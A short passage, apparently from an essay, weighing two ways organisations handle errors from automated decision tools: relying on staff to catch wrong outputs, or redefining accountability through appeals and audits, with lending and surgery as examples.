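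The strategy's greatest drawback is that it depends on people noticing wrong outputs, which even very experienced radiologists often failed to do in the mammogram experiment. An employer can stop demanding an unquestioning attitude, but it can't prevent people from developing one over hundreds of uneventful cases.

With redefinition, the organisation has to pay for appeal staff, auditors, records and advisers, and it often corrects a mistake only after someone has been hurt. For a lender with thousands of routine applications, these drawbacks are probably easier to accept than asking every officer to stay suspicious all day. But an appeal can't undo a major operation. If the surgeon deciding whether to operate has the time and knowledge to question the tool, the hospital would do better to keep explainability in the standard sense and give up the time that trust would have saved.
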